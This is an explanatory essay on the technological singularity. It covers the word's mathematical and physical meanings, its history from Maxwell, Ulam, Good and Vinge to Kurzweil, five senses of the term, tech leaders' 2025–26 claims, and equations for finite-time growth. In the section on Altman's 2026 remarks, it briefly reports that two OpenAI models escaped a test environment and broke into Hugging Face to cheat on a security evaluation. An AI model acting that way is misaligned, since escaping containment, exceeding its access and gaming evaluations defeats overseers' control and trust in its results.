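# The Technological Singularity: Its Meanings, Its Mathematics, and Whether "After the Singularity" Makes Sense

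## Where the word comes from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical future point at which self-improving machines would make progress without bound, or at least progress that people could no longer follow. Mathematicians sketched the idea in the 1950s and 1960s, a science-fiction writer gave it its present name in the 1980s, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it in 2005, predicting it for 2045. The word "singularity" is older than the idea. It is a technical term in mathematics and in the physics of black holes, and the people who borrowed it did not all have the same meaning in mind.

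### In mathematics and in black holes

The function f(x) = 1/x gives a simple example of a singularity. Its value is 1 at x = 1, 10 at x = 0.1, and 1,000 at x = 0.001, and it exceeds any given number when x is positive and close enough to zero. At x = 0 the function has no value, because division by zero is undefined, and mathematicians call that point a singularity. Infinity describes how the values grow as x approaches zero, so it is imprecise to say, as people often do, that the function "equals infinity" at zero. Mathematicians also use the word for points where a curve has a sharp corner or a jump, because the usual rules for smooth functions fail there even though every value stays finite.

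A black hole forms when gravity crushes enough matter into a small enough space. At its centre, the equations of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, give infinite density and infinite curvature of space and time. Physicists call this the singularity, and most take the infinities as a sign that the theory has failed there. The event horizon is a boundary well away from the centre. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon, but neither light nor any other signal from inside it can reach an observer outside.

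Popular writing often confuses the singularity at the centre of a black hole with the event horizon around it. Computerwoche's *QuickStudy*, a trade-press explainer, wrongly gives "singularity" as the cosmologists' word for an event horizon. A text from the Long Now Foundation, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking, distinguishes the two and quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking's remark that our ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity. The distinction matters because general relativity fails at the centre but still works at the horizon, where the outside observer only lacks information.

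### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Exponential growth is growth by a constant percentage per unit of time, so the doubling time stays the same. Hyperbolic growth follows the curve of 1/x towards its singularity. At time t, the quantity is proportional to 1/(t* − t), where t* is a fixed future date, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the table, both kinds of growth start at 1 and reach 2 after fifty years.

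| Year | Exponential (doubles every 50 years) | Hyperbolic, 100/(100 − year) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |
| 75 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 90 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 99 | 3.9 | 100 |
| 99.9 | 4.0 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 4 | no value |

The hyperbolic quantity takes 50 years to double for the first time, then 25, then 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. These infinitely many intervals add up to exactly 100 years. The exponential quantity reaches 4 in year 100 and 8 in year 150. A higher percentage growth rate would make it climb faster, but its value would still be finite on every date, so it would have no singularity.

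This is easy to miss on a graph, because a long run of exponential growth on an ordinary scale looks flat and then almost vertical. The place where it seems to bend depends on the choice of axes. Phillip Stephens (2015), in *The Technological Singularity*, a thesis on the ideology behind the idea, writes of an "asymptote" on Kurzweil's exponential curve, meaning a vertical line that the curve approaches forever and never crosses. An exponential curve has no vertical asymptote, though a hyperbola does.

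### From Maxwell to Kurzweil

The oldest text usually cited in the term's history is the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's *Essay for the Eranus Club on Science and Free Will*, from February 1873, which does not discuss growth. Maxwell asked whether the progress of physics favours determinism. He called a system stable if an infinitely small change in its present state leads only to an infinitely small change later, and unstable if so small a change can make a finite difference in a finite time. Because nobody measures anything with perfect accuracy, prediction fails wherever a system is unstable. He gave an example from optics. When light passes through certain crystals, a small change in the direction of the ray normally causes a small change in the direction at which it emerges, but close to two special axes the same change throws the emerging ray far off. Maxwell then extended the term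 "singular points" to cover a rock that frost has loosened on a mountainside, a spark in a forest, and a word that starts a war.

Maxwell took from mathematics the idea that a smooth rule can fail at an isolated point, without involving infinity, and he drew from it a limit on foresight. He thought that the higher a being's rank, the more singular points its existence contains, and that one can often predict what people will do between them, whereas later writers described a single singularity for the whole species. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* counts Maxwell's essay among the forerunners of the modern idea, and the two do share a limit on prediction. Evidence that Maxwell influenced later writers is harder to find. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, is the essay that did most to spread the term, and Maxwell is not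 among its thirty sources.

Stephens credits the American historian Henry Adams with the first account of history speeding itself up through technology. The account, written in the early twentieth century, included a formula based on coal consumption and a forecast date of 2025.

The word "singularity" was first applied to technological progress in an obituary. John von Neumann, the Hungarian-American mathematician who worked on the theory of early computers, died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology was progressing ever faster and changing human life. This progress, Ulam wrote, seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. That sentence is the only record of the remark. It contains no date, no argument and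 no reference to machines that design machines, and it leaves unclear which of the two men chose the word. Even so, Transpolitica later printed the sentence as von Neumann's own speech, and Stephens dates von Neumann's use of the term to 1958, the year after he died.

"Essential singularity" is a technical term from the study of functions of complex numbers. Near the singularity of 1/x, the values grow in size without limit. Near an essential singularity, they approach no limit, finite or infinite. However close one stays to the point, the function comes arbitrarily close to every complex number. Ulam and von Neumann both knew this, though nobody can now tell whether they meant "essential" so strictly. On the next page Ulam remarks that von Neumann's knowledge of ancient history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", which is the technique of extending a function beyond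 the region where one already knows it. Such an extension cannot pass through a singularity. Ulam does not connect the two remarks, but together they suggest that the curve of history has a point through which nobody can extend it, whether or not anything becomes infinite there.

The British statistician I. J. Good described a mechanism for the singularity without using the word. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) imagined a machine capable enough that people could have it design a better one, after which he expected an "explosion". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described the stages. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then a more expensive one to match a baby, and then, for a little more money, one to match the baby Newton. They would educate this last machine,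 teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. In a note at the end, he defined "explosive" as "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which is a very high but finite speed.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from Good (1966), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that later writers usually date to 1965. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever, and pointed out that designing machines is one of those activities. He took his image from explosives, not from singular functions or black holes. The philosopher David Chalmers notes in *The Singularity* that people now often call Good's explosion "the singularity", a label it acquired later.

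The central process is now called recursive self-improvement, a loop in which an AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which then does the same. The definition doesn't specify how much people help. In Good's 1962 version they help a good deal, by teaching the machine and asking it to build a successor. He also allowed for a machine that enlarges itself instead of building a replacement, in case a selfish machine did not want to be superseded. Engineers who use an AI system to write the software for the next one are also part of the loop, provided the next one is better at writing such software.

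Vinge, who taught at San Diego State University, added the comparison to a black hole. By his own account in 2001, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* records, he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In January 1983 he wrote in the magazine *Omni* that once people create intelligences greater than their own, history will reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly describing a problem for science fiction writers, since he thought nobody could write a realistic story set more than a century ahead without putting a nuclear war in between to hold progress back. The simile's physics is slightly off, because Vinge names the centre of the black hole, but the horizon is what stops outsiders from seeing in.

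Vinge soon dropped the comparison with a black hole. In his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*, which Stephens quotes, a character explains the disappearance of humankind as a Singularity, "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Vinge made much the same point in the 1993 essay, a talk for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored. He wrote that people must discard their models at the singularity because a new reality is in force. Physicists say something similar about the centre of a black hole, where the theory itself breaks down. But Vinge's version has no infinities, since he described the pace of change as an "exponential runaway", and exponential growth stays finite at every date.

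Vinge was definite that the cause would be the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He saw four routes to it: computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, and biological improvements to the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also returned to Ulam's sentence. He thought von Neumann had ordinary technical progress in mind, whereas he himself saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. In 2001 he clarified that he agreed with von Neumann that what follows the singularity is unknowable, but disagreed about why.

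Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) relies on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, according to which technologies improve exponentially. In the definition that Transpolitica quotes, the Singularity is a future period when change is so fast and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. In the book's epilogue, he explains that a mathematical singularity is in essence infinity, and that the function formally has no value there. His own growth curve contains no such point, and his date of 2045 for the Singularity does not come from one.

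AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a research group's summary of his reasoning, explains how he arrived at 2045. Kurzweil projected that by the mid-2040s the computing capacity produced in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. He rejected the early 2030s because intelligence would not yet have expanded profoundly enough. So 2045 is when a smooth curve crosses a threshold that Kurzweil chose. He came close to saying this in a radio interview, WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, where he called a billionfold rise "such a profound transformation that we call it a singularity". A quantity that doubles every year rises a billionfold in about thirty years and a millionfold in about twenty, so the choice of factor can move the date by a decade. The publisher's description of a later book by Kurzweil gives a millionfold increase and keeps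 the year 2045, though the millionfold and billionfold figures may not measure quite the same thing.

Other writers have brought infinity back into the explanation. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name of Kurzweil's event to a function that shoots off towards infinity, and takes that function to be the rate of progress. That is a natural reading of the word, but an exponential projection is finite in 2045 and in every year after it. In BBC Science Focus' *Here's how strange 2050 will be*, Kurzweil himself gave a different derivation, saying that in physics a singularity is something so powerful that it exceeds our understanding. Physicists use the word more narrowly, and his explanation is much closer to Vinge's 1983 simile than to anything in the equations.

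## What people mean by "the singularity"

People now use "the singularity" for at least five different things, and a fact that settles one often has no bearing on the others. For example, a machine could outthink every human without anything becoming infinite, and technology could speed up for centuries even if machines never outthought anyone. So when somebody announces that the singularity has begun, it helps to ask what would show that they are wrong.

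### Five senses and how to test them

In the infinite-growth sense, the singularity is a date by which some quantity grows past every finite level. In 1985, the American computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published a model in which the capacity of AI research becomes infinite after a finite number of years. Anyone who holds this view has to name the quantity and the date, which makes the prediction easy to refute. In 1960, the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted world population to a curve that becomes infinite on 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and the population is about eight billion. Confirming such a prediction is much harder because every measurement is finite. The closest possible confirmation would be a long run of doublings, each taking about half as long as the last, that continued on schedule until just before the date.

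Good held the intelligence-explosion sense, in which the singularity is a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence through recursive self-improvement. This sense doesn't require anything to become infinite. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI, holds it too. In an essay on schools of thought about the singularity, Yudkowsky (2007) compared this self-improvement to nuclear fission, because it keeps growing if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. At an average of 0.9, one improvement leads to a total of ten, counting itself, and the process dies out. At an average of 1.1, the fiftieth round alone contains more than a hundred improvements.

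Showing that such an explosion had happened would require evidence that AI systems did most of the work of designing their successors and that, as a result, capability climbed far past the human level within a short time. The claim fails if machines take over the research but progress continues at its old pace. Each author has to specify how short "a short time" is, because otherwise no evidence could count against the claim.

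In the superintelligence sense, the singularity is the arrival of machines far more intelligent than any human, however they come about. Even a machine that took engineers two centuries to build would count. Vinge held this view in 1993, except that he also counted enhanced human brains. To qualify, a machine must outperform the best people by a wide margin in almost every field of intellectual work, so one that still loses in large areas doesn't qualify, however brilliant it is elsewhere.

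Vinge is also the main proponent of the unpredictability sense, in which the singularity is a time beyond which people today can foresee little or nothing. To test this claim, someone would have to record forecasts now and score them after the supposed barrier has passed. The claim holds if well-informed forecasters did no better than people guessing, and it fails if they got the main features of the later world right. A few misses would prove little, because forecasters have always had those.

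Kurzweil uses the word in the acceleration sense, for a period of ever faster technological change with no single decisive moment. In a weak sense, "ever faster" means that the amount of change per year keeps rising. Ordinary exponential growth meets that condition, so by this reading the singularity has been under way since the Industrial Revolution at the latest. In a stricter sense, the percentage growth rate must itself rise, and steady or falling growth rates across broad measures of technology and output would refute the claim. Under either reading, someone has to choose how fast change must be to count as a singularity, as Kurzweil did when he settled on a billionfold rise.

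Everyday definitions tend to combine several senses of the term. Mint's *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI is now at 'singularity' stage*, a newspaper explainer, describes a point where AI overtakes human intelligence and begins improving at a rate that people find hard to predict or control. This definition includes superintelligence, acceleration and unpredictability. If machines overtook people but then improved slowly, a reader could not tell from this definition alone whether the singularity had happened.

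### How earlier writers divided the field

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the same difficulty in 1998, in a comment on Vinge's idea. He observed that authors used the word in different senses, and that sometimes even a single author did. He separated three claims: that technological development becomes extremely fast (verticality), that people create a superhuman artificial intelligence (superintelligence), and that nobody can predict what happens after a certain point, except perhaps for what follows directly from the laws of physics (unpredictability).

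Vinge seemed to believe all three claims, but Bostrom could not tell whether all three were part of Vinge's definition. Suppose superhuman machines arrive and technology advances rapidly, yet people had predicted the result quite well. Either there was no singularity, or Vinge misdescribed it. Bostrom called the question purely verbal but wanted an answer so that people would stop talking past one another.

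Bostrom's superintelligence and unpredictability correspond to the senses of the same names. Verticality is broader. It covers both acceleration and the speed of an intelligence explosion, and taken literally, as a vertical line on a graph, it would mean infinite growth. Bostrom did not think speed alone was enough for a singularity. If engineers learned to build things atom by atom but had no superintelligence to help them, he expected very fast progress but no singularity, because people would still need years to solve the design problems.

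Yudkowsky described three schools of thought, each with a modest core claim and a strong one. The Accelerating Change school, which includes Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. Its strong claim is that technology follows smooth curves, usually exponential, from which forecasters can derive fairly precise dates. The Event Horizon school, which Yudkowsky identifies with Vinge, holds that minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind from the present. Its strong claim is that only a mind at least as smart could predict what such a mind would do, which would make the future after its creation absolutely unpredictable. The Intelligence Explosion school holds that smarter minds can design still smarter ones. Its strong claim is that this loop produces superintelligence before it meets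 physical limits.

Superintelligence has no school of its own in this scheme because two of the schools already assume it. The scheme also leaves out infinite growth, since even the intelligence explosion Yudkowsky describes ends at the limits of physics. Yudkowsky objected to definitions that support no argument, including one the Extropians had once used. The Extropians, who hoped to transcend human limits through technology, had defined the Singularity as an inflection point, the time when technology develops fastest, just before it starts to slow. Yudkowsky's objection was that this definition doesn't imply anything about what would follow from reaching that point.

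In the 2012 collection *Singularity Hypotheses*, Amnon Eden and colleagues proposed a template in which a singularity hypothesis consists of a quantity, an account of its acceleration and a predicted discontinuity in history. Some versions fit it only partly. Kurzweil has a quantity, computing capacity, and a growth curve for it, but his discontinuity is only the year in which the curve crosses his threshold. The superintelligence sense has a quantity and a discontinuity but doesn't require acceleration.

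The economist Robin Hanson describes the history of the human economy as a sequence of exponential growth modes, each far faster than the last. He estimates that the economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up nearly 280-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another jump in that range would make the economy double every three weeks to three months. Hanson calls such a jump a singularity, so in his usage the world has already been through at least two. This is close to the acceleration sense, except that his speed-ups come in steps.

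| Sense | Bostrom | Yudkowsky | Eden and colleagues' scheme | Hanson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite growth | Verticality, taken literally | None | Any quantity; doubling times shrink towards zero; no value at the singular date | Only if ever faster modes follow without end |
| Intelligence explosion | Verticality with superintelligence | Intelligence Explosion | Intelligence; each generation speeds up the next; machines far surpass people | A possible cause of the next mode |
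| Superintelligence | Superintelligence | Assumed by two schools | Intelligence; acceleration optional; machines far surpass people | A possible cause of the next mode |
| Unpredictability | Unpredictability | Event Horizon | No quantity needed; foresight ends | None |
| Acceleration | Verticality | Accelerating Change | Technology or output; growth speeds up; no single break | The next mode |

By the 2010s some of these writers had lost interest in the word. Bostrom opens his book *Superintelligence* with the sequence of growth modes but puts little weight on it, and he sets aside the "miscellaneous notions" that people call the singularity. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI risk, notes that writers have used the term inconsistently. It adds that researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, no longer use it much.

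### Which senses imply or exclude one another

By definition, an intelligence explosion involves superintelligence and a burst of acceleration. But superintelligence could arrive without an explosion. People might reach it by slow engineering, or build one machine far smarter than themselves and find that it cannot improve on its own design. An explosion does not require infinite growth, since Good asked only for progress far faster than any before it, but it does not rule it out. Whether an endless chain of improvements reaches infinity by a finite date depends on how quickly the time between generations shrinks.

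For technology to become infinite by a finite date, its growth must accelerate in the strict sense, since exponential growth is not enough. Such growth implies nothing about intelligence, and von Foerster's curve only counted people. Strict acceleration can also continue forever without reaching infinity on any date. Each of Hanson's growth modes stays finite, for example. But if modes followed one another without end, each with the same number of doublings and a hundred times as fast as the last, their durations would add up to a finite total, and the economy would become infinite by a finite date.

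Unpredictability differs from the other four senses because it concerns what people can know rather than what happens. None of the other four strictly implies it. A superintelligence might do largely what its builders designed it to do, and Bostrom thought that people could foresee some of its behaviour. Transpolitica adds that people can be confident the changes will be profound without knowing what they will be. Unpredictability also does not require clever machines, since a nuclear war could end useful forecasting too.

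Yudkowsky's main point in 2007 was that the three core claims support one another, while the three strong claims tend to contradict one another. He gave the example of a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Kurzweil uses this kind of method. Such a forecast conflicts with Vinge's view because it requires predicting what smarter minds will do, which Vinge thought nobody could do. It also conflicts with an intelligence explosion, because once machines do the research at the speed of transistors, progress should outpace the old curve.

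Kurzweil's view only partly conflicts with Vinge's. Kurzweil uses his curve to predict total computing capacity, and people can often predict a total without knowing the details. An insurer, for example, can forecast the number of deaths in a city without knowing who will die. Yudkowsky illustrated the Event Horizon view with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997. A weaker player can be fairly confident that Deep Blue will win without being able to predict its moves.

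The conflict with the intelligence explosion is harder to resolve. If growth stays on the same exponential after machines take over the research, their extra intelligence has not changed the growth rate. Kurzweil could reply that advances get harder to make as fast as the researchers get better, but he would then have to explain why the two effects cancel exactly.

### Who says it has begun

From 2025 onwards, several leaders of technology companies announced that the singularity was near or had arrived. Elon Musk's announcements are the shortest. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) quotes his January 2026 declaration that "we have entered the singularity", which *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1* (The Free Press Journal) identifies as a post on X. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in July he wrote on X,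 "We are in the Singularity", in response to a post about recent AI advances. Neither statement defines the singularity or gives a test for it, so both fit almost any sense of the term. They fit poorly only with the infinite-growth sense, which makes the singularity a single date rather than a period people can enter and be in.

Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, makes a weaker claim. According to Kahn, he told a Stanford University podcast that humanity was "in the foothills of the singularity". A Romanian news item, Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI*, dates the phrase to May 2026 and adds his estimate that AI could have a hundred times the impact of the Industrial Revolution. Hassabis thus puts the singularity in the future and seems to expect a gradual approach to it, which fits acceleration best. His comparison with the Industrial Revolution is similar to Hanson's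 growth modes, but "impact" is not a growth rate, and nobody could check the factor of a hundred without a way to measure impact. The same item reports that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as speculation.

Patrick and John Collison, the brothers who founded the payments company Stripe, dated the start of the singularity to 1 January 2026. Patrick opened a company conference on 29 April by calling the day "day 119 of the singularity", according to The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026). On 19 August, the brothers and their colleague Will Gaybrick wrote to investors that "we decided that January 1st marked the beginning of the singularity" (Stripe, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) was the first to report the letter. Kahn's version of the sentence omits "we decided" and has the world enter the singularity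 on that date. The original is more modest, since it records a choice about how to run a company.

The Collisons called the term fuzzy and perhaps already overworked. They used it because of a large "inflection" in long-run trends, such as a huge increase in the rate at which people start firms. By "inflection" they meant an upward bend, whereas the Extropians' inflection point is where progress begins to slow. Stripe told Kahn that incorporations through its service for new companies had more than doubled and that sign-ups had risen 50 percent in a year. Kahn also cites a Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of US census data that found 20 percent more one-person firms since 2025 and little change in the formation of larger ones.

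This is evidence of acceleration in one part of the economy. It could be the start of one of Hanson's growth modes, but so far it is much too small. Stripe's net revenue in the first half of 2026 was 41 percent higher than a year earlier, a pace at which it would double in two years, while Hanson's next mode would double the whole world economy in weeks or months. The Collisons also attribute some of their customers' rapid growth to selection, because innovative businesses are more likely to choose Stripe. The letter also describes a future "quadrillion-dollar world", with an economy about ten times as large as today's. Reaching that size would take half a century at a doubling time of 15 years, and between ten weeks and ten months in Hanson's next mode.

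ftav, in *The silicon god delusion*, a financial commentary, complained that the letter presents woolly notions with the certainty of axioms. That is fair as regards the date, because the Collisons offer no figures that turn on 1 January in particular. They do name a trend that others can measure, which is more than Musk did. A guest of Patrick Collison's used the word more loosely still. In Stripe's *A conversation with Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman*, one of the two investors takes China's modernization and entry into the World Trade Organization as the best reference point for the singularity, because it connected a cheaper "super intelligence" to the global economy. China's entry was a very large event, but economists followed it with ordinary statistics, and it would not qualify as a singularity in any of the stricter senses.

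Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, made a fuller case in a lecture at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in Bangkok on 17 October 2026. *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (Clark, 2026) uses the term in the acceleration sense, describing a future in which AI systems raise the pace of science and technology so drastically that people find it hard to keep up. Clark said convincing evidence had appeared in 2026 that it had begun.

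Clark then quoted Vinge's 1993 essay, which sets a stricter condition, that greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. Clark's evidence falls short of that. He said that AI systems now write software better than the vast majority of engineers, and that researchers at Anthropic produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. He also pointed to work at the frontier of mathematics and biology. This evidence concerns what machines can do, while he expects the speed-up across science as a whole in "the coming years".

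The lecture suggests a way to test whether Clark's singularity has begun. He noted that for half a century, most countries have employed more and more researchers while research productivity fell. If the singularity has begun, that trend should reverse, and economists can check whether it does. Clark called the lecture *Inside the Event Horizon*, but he used it to advise policymakers on sharing the benefits of AI, which would make little sense if he thought the future was entirely unpredictable.

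In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted "near the singularity; unclear which side". That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) wrote that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". Someone who has crossed a black hole's event horizon cannot turn back but has not yet reached the singularity. Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, took Altman's horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Faster, Please!'s *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* likewise described several feedback loops as central to the forecast, with AI improving research and robots building the infrastructure for better AI. On these readings, Altman was saying that an intelligence explosion had begun.

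Altman wrote that humanity was close to building superintelligence, not that it had already done so. He also did not think the future was unpredictable, since in the same essay he forecast that AI systems would produce novel insights in 2026 and that robots would do physical work by 2027, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*. The first forecast came true. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical papers that an unreleased model had written, and the papers addressed more than 370 outstanding problems. One successful forecast about the following year is weak evidence against the unpredictability sense.

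"We are now, like, in the singularity," Altman said on the Relentless podcast on 25 July 2026. Riemer and Peter (2026) reject this claim in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. Days before the podcast, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to cheat on a security evaluation. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this fell short of a singularity because the AI would also have had to set its own goals and sustain itself. None of the five senses requires that kind of independence, since a superintelligence could take orders and a self-improvement loop can include people. The break-in is therefore poor evidence for or against a singularity.

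Altman's explanation of what he meant fits the acceleration sense. He called progress "one crazy exponential" and said that there had been no single tipping point. According to Mint, he had earlier expected AI to surpass people in most fields by 2030, which could still be four years away. If he meant "exponential" strictly, he also ruled out the infinite-growth sense, since exponential growth stays finite at every date.

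## How growth can reach infinity in a finite time

The best-known argument for infinite growth by a finite date concerns the speed of computers. Suppose that speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and that machines as capable as those people then take over the work. After two years the machines run on hardware twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them only one year. The doubling after that takes six months, the next takes three, and so on. The infinite series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to 4, so speed passes every finite level before four years are up. If a doubling finishes after t years, the speed is then 4/(4 − t) times its initial value, which is the formula for a hyperbola.

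A speed explosion is a runaway increase in how fast machines compute, as distinct from how intelligent they are. Yudkowsky made a brief argument for one in 1996, which Hanson (1996) quoted and answered on a mailing list. Yudkowsky supposed that computing power doubles every two years of subjective time, which is measured by how much thinking the researchers do rather than by an outside clock. Hanson replied that computing power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why each doubling should keep taking two subjective years.

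The second objection is that each doubling may take more research than the one before. If each takes twice as much, the extra work cancels the extra speed, so every doubling takes two years and growth is only exponential. If each takes one and a half times as much, the doublings take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, which add up to 8 years. The argument therefore still works if the research needed increases with each doubling, as long as it increases by a factor of less than two. Yudkowsky (1998) later wrote that he had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback, not as a technical argument, and that nothing justified assuming the same doubling time forever. He also considered the projection pessimistic because it left out any gain in intelligence.

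Later writers often credit the series to Solomonoff, but the model that Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, published is slower and has more parts. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with c = 1 for the human community alone. Spending on machines enlarges c, and it does so faster as computing gets cheaper. The price of computing halves every four years when c = 1, every two years when c = 2, and so on. Together these assumptions give

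dc/dt = R + 0.087(c² − 1)

where R is yearly spending, measured so that R = 1 would buy a second community in one year at the starting price. Because of the c² term, c becomes infinite by a finite date for any positive R. Solomonoff put the "infinity point" 4.62 years away for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. (Integrating his equation directly gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier.) Spending a hundred times as much brings the date forward by only 17 years.

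He guessed that R = 0.1. He expected ten thousand machines, each with the computing power of a human brain, to cost $100 million by 2025, and he assumed spending of $10 million a year. He expected the community to become a hundred times larger within the 11 years, but not infinite, noting that infinities in science usually show that the equations stop being valid near that point. By his equation, c reaches 100 only about six weeks before the infinity point, so even this forecast depends on the equation holding almost until that point.

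### The power-law equation

One equation covers the shrinking doublings and many other cases:

dA/dt = kA^r

In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, A is the level of whatever is growing, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. This leaves aside whether any such number can measure intelligence. The positive constant k sets the pace, and r sets the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, dA/dt becomes 2^r times as large. If r = 1, dA/dt doubles too, so the percentage growth rate stays the same. If r = 2, it quadruples, and the percentage growth rate doubles. If r = ½, it rises by only 41 percent, and the percentage growth rate falls.

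To solve the equation for any r except 1, divide both sides by A^r and integrate. With A₀ for the level at the start, the result is

A^(1−r) = A₀^(1−r) + (1 − r)kt

When r is below 1 but not negative, the right-hand side rises forever at a steady rate, and A eventually grows like time raised to the power 1/(1 − r). That means a straight line for r = 0 and a square for r = ½. Negative values of r give growth slower than a straight line. At r = 1 the solution is the exponential A₀e^(kt). When r is above 1, the left-hand side is 1/A^(r−1), and it falls in a straight line until it hits zero. As it nears zero, A grows past every finite level. The singular date is

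t* = 1/((r − 1)kA₀^(r−1))

If r = 2, k = 0.1 and A starts at 1, the solution is 1/A = 1 − 0.1t. A reaches 10 after 9 years, 100 after 9.9 years and infinity after 10 years. The table compares this with smaller values of r for the same k and starting level.

| Year | r = 0 | r = ½ | r = 1 | r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 1.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
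| 9.9 | 1.99 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

Any r above 1 gives a singular date, though it may be far off. In the same example, the date is year 5 for r = 3, year 100 for r = 1.1 and year 1,000 for r = 1.01. The roboticist Hans Moravec was surprised that an exponent as small as 2 was enough. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he then wrote the exponent as (n + 1)/n and found a singular date at t = n, with k and the starting level both equal to 1. As n grows, the exponent approaches 1 and the date gets later, but there is no singular date when the exponent is exactly 1.

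The series of shrinking doublings corresponds to r = 2, since each doubling of speed halves the time to the next. The smooth equation reaches infinity in about 2.9 years instead of the series' 4, because each gain in speed takes effect immediately rather than when a doubling is complete. In *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, Kendiukhov (2020) used the smooth version with an 18-month doubling time and calculated that speed would reach infinity 2.16 years after AI matches its human engineers, compared with 3 years for discrete doublings. He added about ten years for processors to catch up with people, assuming people were a hundred times ahead, and offered the total of 12 years only as an illustration.

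The exponent r combines opposing effects. The philosopher Toby Ord shows this in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), using a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In that model, doubling the number of researchers multiplies their output by 2^λ, where λ is at most 1 because researchers duplicate one another's work. New ideas also get harder to find as A grows, and a positive number β measures how quickly. With a fixed number of human researchers, r is 1 − β, which is always below 1, so progress is slower than exponential. If AI systems do the research on a fixed stock of computers, and A measures how efficiently they use them, then doubling A has the same effect as doubling the number of researchers, and r becomes 1 + λ − β. The model then has a singular date if λ is greater than β, meaning that the extra research labour more than makes up for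 the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

In the power-law equation, growth either has a singular date or is exponential or slower. Equations that don't use a power of A can give growth between the two. Moravec had already met such cases in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). He first assumed that each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers, and that computers add knowledge in proportion to their speed, which gives r = 2 for speed. He thought this too optimistic, because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete, so he tried weaker assumptions. If computing power rises in proportion to knowledge, growth is exponential. If it rises with the square of knowledge, because both the number of computers and the power of each are increasing, there is again a singular date. He could not solve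 the cases in between, and guessed that growth just short of a singularity would be too fast for any computer to calculate.

Growth faster than exponential doesn't always reach infinity in a finite time. Four years later he tried an equation only slightly steeper than exponential growth, dx/dt = x(1 + log x), and found a solution that rises very fast but stays finite at every date. Squaring the whole factor in brackets made the solution reach infinity at a finite date again.

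Ord explains why by replacing kA^r with an arbitrary function, so that dA/dt = f(A), and asking how long A takes to reach infinity. Each small gain takes a time equal to the gain divided by the speed f(A), so the total time is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting level to infinity. If that integral converges, its value gives the singular date. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. It also requires f(A) to stay positive at every level, since otherwise growth stalls.

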